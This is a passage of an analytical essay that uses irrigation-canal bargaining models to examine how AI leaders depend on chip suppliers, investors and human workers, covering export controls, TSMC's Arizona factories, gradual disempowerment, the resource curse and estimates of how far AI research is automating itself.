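Several middle powers acting together could withstand retaliation better than one acting alone. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines, optics, wafers and memory that American companies need. Brookings advises them to cooperate but not to use these supplies as a threat, since that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid.

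The United States may also try to stop trailing countries from organizing separately. It leads Pax Silica, a supply-chain initiative with 24 signatories that include Japan, South Korea and the European Union. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter warning that members couldn't also belong to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. The draft was undated, and Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone would send it. If the United States adopted that position, it would be acting like an upstream irrigator who offers some neighbors water on condition that they stay out of the downstream farmers' association.

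### When the supplier isn't the one who wants a share

On a canal, the household that sends a worker also needs the water, but in AI the parties that control a needed input are often not the ones that want the benefits. ASML makes the machines and the Dutch government controls the export licenses, while the people who might want more of AI's benefits include Dutch patients, German manufacturers and French developers. ASML's shareholders may be satisfied with a high price for the machines, and Dylan thinks the company could charge much more than it does. A higher price would move some of the income from AI to ASML, but it wouldn't give anyone in Europe better access to a model.

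In September 2025, ASML announced an investment of €1.3 billion in Mistral for about 11 percent of the company. The stake gave a chip industry supplier part ownership of a trailing AI developer and, in theory, a new reason to use its machines as leverage to get Mistral a better deal.

That reason is probably weak in practice. ASML spent about €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, twelve times what it invested in Mistral, and it wouldn't risk a business of that size to help a company in which it holds a minority stake. Stopping the machines would also eventually hurt Mistral, which depends on Nvidia's chips. The investment gives ASML a share of Mistral's future profits, which it can collect without threatening anyone.

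China fits the canal comparison much better because the same state licenses mineral exports, directs industrial policy and wants its companies to have advanced AI. South Korea comes fairly close, since its government supports Korean AI models and has a strong interest in its memory companies, but SK Hynix and Samsung answer to their shareholders.

### Copies, rivals and retaliation

The comparison with irrigation is weak in several places. A developer that lets another company use its model still has the model, whereas the water a head-ender floods his field with is gone. Sharing a model should therefore be easier than sharing water, and a leader that refuses is usually protecting its lead or worried about misuse.

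Followers can also get copies without the leaders' consent. Since January 2026, the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Developers can train a cheaper model on a better one's answers, a method called distillation. These options give followers a fallback if bargaining fails, which should get them better terms, as a job in town did for the tail-ender.

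A copied model still needs chips and electricity to run. Computing power is the part of AI that most resembles canal water, because two users can't have the same hour of a chip's time. A country with too few chips can't make full use of free models, just as a farmer with a right to water can't use it without a channel to his field.

A bigger difference is that a leader may want a follower to fail. Ostrom and Gardner's upstream farmer loses nothing when his neighbor has a good harvest. The United States and China are military rivals, and each may count the other's progress as its own loss.

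In the earlier two-farmer example, suppose H counts every unit that T nets as a unit lost to himself. The two farmers can still net 100 together if they cooperate and 50 if they don't, but each unit that goes to T now reduces H's payoff by two, one from the water he gives up and one from rivalry. If T nets t, H's gain from agreement is 50 − 2t, and the Nash bargaining solution maximizes t(50 − 2t). T therefore nets 12.5 instead of 25, even though H needs T's labor as much as before.

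Rivalry also gives H a reason to undermine T's options outside their agreement. Suppose again that T can net 20 in town. Without an agreement, H nets 50 from the canal but feels 20 worse off because of T's job. Getting T fired would be worth 20 to H, even if T never worked on the canal again. A head-ender who didn't see T as a rival would gain from the firing only if it made T accept a worse bargain. This may be why a government would restrict chip sales to a rival even when its own companies lose the business. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95 percent to almost nothing in a few years, though China's own ban on purchases contributed.

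Leaders can also withhold much more than a head-ender can. The head-ender controls the water, but the tail-ender brings his own labor and tools. The United States, by contrast, supplies parts and software that ASML, TSMC and the Korean memory makers need to make their own products. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing AI for robots, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so an American export rule could stop the project no matter how much Japanese factory data it had collected.

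In June 2026, the United States showed that it could also cut off access to models. According to Brookings, an export-control directive required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A head-ender who closes the canal to his neighbors keeps the water for himself, but here American users lost access too.

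## What could end the AI leaders' dependence on others

A concrete headworks can make downstream farmers' maintenance labor unnecessary, and AI leaders may also find ways to do without some of the people and countries they rely on. They can make chips at home, fund themselves with investors' money instead of customers' payments, or use AI to do work that people do now.

### Chips made in Arizona

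The United States is trying to replace chips from Taiwan mainly by having TSMC build factories near Phoenix, Arizona. TSMC has pledged to invest $265 billion in American chipmaking, including $100 billion added in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion* (2026). The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 paid for part of the project. The site makes chips for Nvidia, Apple, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm. Work on its fifth phase is due to start on December 4, 2026, according to PBS News' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for a high-stakes expansion* (2026).

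Most of TSMC's Arizona site doesn't produce anything yet. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the first factory was increasing its output and already contributing to profits. TSMC planned to start moving equipment into the second factory in the last quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027. It had only begun preparing the land for the fourth.

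Arizona also trails Taiwan in chip technology. Chipmakers label each generation of their manufacturing process in nanometers, with lower numbers for newer processes. The Arizona site makes four- and five-nanometer chips and probably won't make two-nanometer chips until about 2030, according to Jacobs in *Apple is quietly assembling a US chip supply chain*. TSMC already makes those in Taiwan, where its factories turn out more than 100,000 wafers a month. The delay matters less for AI than for phones, because Nvidia can make some of its Blackwell AI processors with the older process.

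Finished processors still need packaging, most of which TSMC does in Taiwan. The American company Amkor is building two packaging plants near the Phoenix site and expects to open the first in 2027. It has also signed a ten-year agreement with TSMC to expand advanced packaging in Arizona (Chen, 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*). Even when those plants are running, most of the memory will come from South Korea. The Arizona factories also need lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML as much as the factories in Taiwan do, so building more factories in Arizona increases American demand for those machines.

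Replacing one supplier can even strengthen the others. Suppose an AI chip is worth 90 to a leader and requires a processor from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. To keep the example simple, ignore the suppliers' costs. If any of the three refuses to take part, nobody gets anything, so the Nash bargaining solution gives each of them 30. If the leader learns to make the processor itself, it has to bargain only with the memory supplier, and each gets 45. Taiwan has lost 30, and half of that has gone to South Korea. (The memory supplier would get less if it had to compete with other memory makers.)

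TSMC still owns the factories in Arizona and develops its newest processes in Taiwan. But the Taiwanese government can stop shipments from its own ports and not from Phoenix, so each new factory in Arizona reduces Taiwan's leverage. TSMC has less reason to care, since it gets paid wherever it makes the chips. If Taiwan wants something in return for the move, it should ask while most of the factories are unfinished, just as downstream farmers should settle their share of the water before they agree to a permanent headworks.

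### Living on investors' money

Investors' money might free an AI developer from needing its present customers, much as a donor's money can free upstream irrigators from needing downstream farmers' labor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, and grown even faster at Anthropic, but that outside investment still pays for most of their spending. A developer funded this way could survive a temporary loss of sales.

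Users might also lose more from a boycott than the developers would. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The answers implied that users benefit from chatbots by much more than the companies earn from providing them. But a user who can switch to another company's chatbot would lose much less.

But investors, unlike donors, want their money back, so their funding protects a developer only from a short boycott and makes a lasting one more damaging. Suppose a developer spends 100 a year, with 40 coming from customers and 60 from investors who expect customer revenue to triple to 120 next year. If customers stay away for three months, the developer loses 10, which investors will probably cover if they expect the customers to return. If customers seem to have left for good, investors have no reason to put in their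 60 either, and the developer loses all 100.

The nearly $286 billion of private investment in American AI in 2025 was therefore largely a bet on future customers, who don't have to be the current ones. If investors expect most of the revenue to come from American companies that replace their staff with AI, a boycott by users in Brazil or Italy won't worry them much.

Google and Meta are closer to the farmers with a generous donor, because they can pay for AI with advertising profits. A government could also pay for AI with taxes. But Google and Meta sell many of their ads abroad, where trailing countries can regulate or tax them.

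### When institutions no longer need people

Automated labor could take bargaining power from far more people than domestic chips would, because most people have little to offer except their work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need them. People deliberately influence these institutions by voting and choosing what to buy, but their work also gives them influence. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a willing army has a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders.

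AI could end leaders' dependence on other people without seizing power or disobeying anyone. If AI did most of the work, governments would collect most of their taxes from its profits and would have less to gain from healthy, educated citizens. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce their need for soldiers and make protests easier to suppress. Companies and governments that kept people in jobs AI could do would risk losing out to rivals that didn't, so Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to keep replacing people even if many dislike it.

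They distinguish two ways this could end. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than ever, perhaps living on government payments or shares, but have little influence over what happens. Similarly, a tail-ender whose neighbor can't use all the water from a new headworks nets more than before but has no say in how much he gets. In "absolute disempowerment", people can't afford even necessities, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

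Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument by comparing AI with oil. A company offers paid family leave if that gets it better employees, and a government builds schools if educated citizens will pay more tax. They argue that a government that gets its income from oil has less reason to spend money on its people, and that AI would put companies and governments everywhere in the same position. They expect companies to first stop hiring beginners, then lay off increasingly senior staff.

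One of their examples, the Democratic Republic of Congo, is weak. The country has untapped minerals worth more than $24 trillion and a very poor population. But minerals in the ground don't give a government any income, so they can't have made it independent of its citizens. Wars and weak institutions explain more of Congo's poverty.

The canal examples also suggest that AI could weaken people's bargaining power more than oil has. Oil is like water that arrives without maintenance, which didn't reduce T's net gain because H still wanted the extra water from T's labor. A government with oil may likewise still want its citizens' taxes, though perhaps less urgently. AI that can do a citizen's job is more like the cheap hired workers who took away most of T's gain in the landslide example.

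### What oil has done to governments

Researchers disagree about whether oil makes governments less democratic. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). He found that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, and not only in the Middle East, even after he controlled for income and other influences. Governments with oil could keep taxes low, buy support and spend more on security forces.

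Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that comparing different countries can be misleading. If a country was a dictatorship long before anyone found oil there, oil can't be the original cause. They followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to the 19th century. Increases in reliance on oil and minerals weren't associated with a move toward dictatorship, and in some of their results were associated with a move away from it.

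Following one country over time can miss oil's effect on its government. A dictatorship that finds oil and remains a dictatorship shows no change, even if it would have become a democracy without the oil. Haber and Menaldo tried to account for this by comparing such countries with others in the same region that had few resources. That helps only if the neighbors are a good guide to what would have happened without the oil.

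Both findings could be right for different periods. Smith and Waldner suggest in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that oil may have had this political effect only after the price increases of the 1970s, or only in certain places. They note that the United States and Canada used income from natural resources to help them industrialize and remained democratic, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

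These cases give some reason to think that an established democracy can survive a large new source of income. But the United States and Canada never lived mainly on oil, and their governments kept taxing workers. Oil also can't do the work of police or tax officials, so even the richest oil state needs people to run it. Oil states are therefore weak evidence about a government that could automate its police and civil service as well as its economy.

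### Votes, law and ownership

People can also restrain the powerful without having labor to withhold. Retired people do little paid work, but they vote, so politicians are careful with their pensions. Few of the residents who oppose data centers probably had any work to withhold from the developers, but Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

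The law can protect people whose labor nobody needs, and shareholders receive dividends whether or not they work. These protections, like a weir that divides water among farmers, work only while somebody stops the powerful from tampering with them.

Kulveit and colleagues think that AI could weaken the people who can stop AI leaders. AI may replace some of the judges and police officers who enforce the law. Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI to write legislation and explain it to them. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would no longer need citizens' taxes, and citizens would depend on it for their living.

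That argument requires AI to keep advancing while people lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress. That assumption is questionable because people would still have votes and jobs in the early stages and could use them to slow AI down. Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition between companies and between countries would make slowing down expensive. The canceled data centers show that voters sometimes accept that expense, at least when the data centers would be built near them.

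Votes do much less for people in trailing countries. An unemployed American can vote against a senator who favors AI companies, but an unemployed Indian can't. Foreigners can get shares more easily than votes. A country whose chips or minerals the leaders still need could ask for shares in their AI companies, and would keep receiving dividends after the leaders stopped needing its supplies. The leaders' governments could freeze those shares in a dispute, so shares would be safer for an ally than for a rival.

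### How much AI research still needs people

AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and they publish the best figures on replacing workers. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of this research its model Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

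Claude at least collaborates on more than 90 percent of the work, but in roughly two-thirds of it a person still directs Claude closely. Anthropic found no area in which Claude works without people. A fully autonomous system would have to find a problem, decide what to do about it, test a solution and put it into use.

Anthropic produced these figures itself from staff messages and other internal records. The company has an interest in seeming advanced, though it also published the index while calling for more public information about the risks. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to let outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to its employees'. The evaluators may be able to check the index.

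OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports how often people have to step in when the company's AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks, are working. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and the figures leave out those with an uncertain outcome.

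By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people. The agents' share of the research may be smaller than their three-quarters share of the hours, because an agent can spend eight hours on something a person would have done in one, or on something nobody needed. Agents did very little of the high-level planning, and OpenAI reports that people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

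OpenAI considers this enough to meet its goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026. By March 2028, it aims to have an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. If it succeeds, it will have automated much of the work its people still do.

Partial automation can make the remaining people more important. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its software in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, as a result, people can't review the code as fast as Claude writes it. Suppose a project's time is split equally between writing code and reviewing it. If AI writes the code ten times faster, the project still takes 55 percent as long as before. Even if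 the writing took no time, the project would take half as long as before, and the reviewers would determine its pace.

Reviewers in that position could ask for a lot, though perhaps only for a short time. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do them all. A high salary at an AI company is therefore poor evidence that its researchers will keep their bargaining power.

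Outside AI companies, there is much less sign that AI is replacing workers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Executives may be slow to notice changes, but most employers evidently still need their workers.

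### Can AI research speed itself up?

AI research could make the leaders much more independent if each model helped build a better one quickly enough. Cunningham and colleagues call this "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if a developer adds no more researchers or computing power. Suppliers of those inputs could then no longer hold back the leaders' growth, though the leaders would still need electricity and replacements for worn-out chips.

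To estimate whether this is happening, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers:

r × e × c > 1.

Here r measures how much AI algorithms improve with extra research effort, e is the proportional increase in research effort from a one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index, and c measures how much the index rises as algorithms improve. They estimate r at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They put c at about 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. So e has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher must make research more than about 15 percent more productive.

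The best available figure is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent a point:

1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4.

Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

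Even 9 percent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain, and making an engineer faster doesn't speed up research as a whole by as much. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, also found that an earlier staff survey Anthropic had used in a risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

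However, the recent gain per point could be higher than the average over all 16 points. Suppose the engineers were only 1.3 times as productive after the first eight points but four times as productive after all 16. The gain over the last eight would then be about 15 percent a point, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been growing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

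A shortage of chips could still prevent it. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and the agents that replace them need it too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Replacing researchers with agents therefore reduces the researchers' bargaining power but may increase that of the companies and countries that supply the chips.
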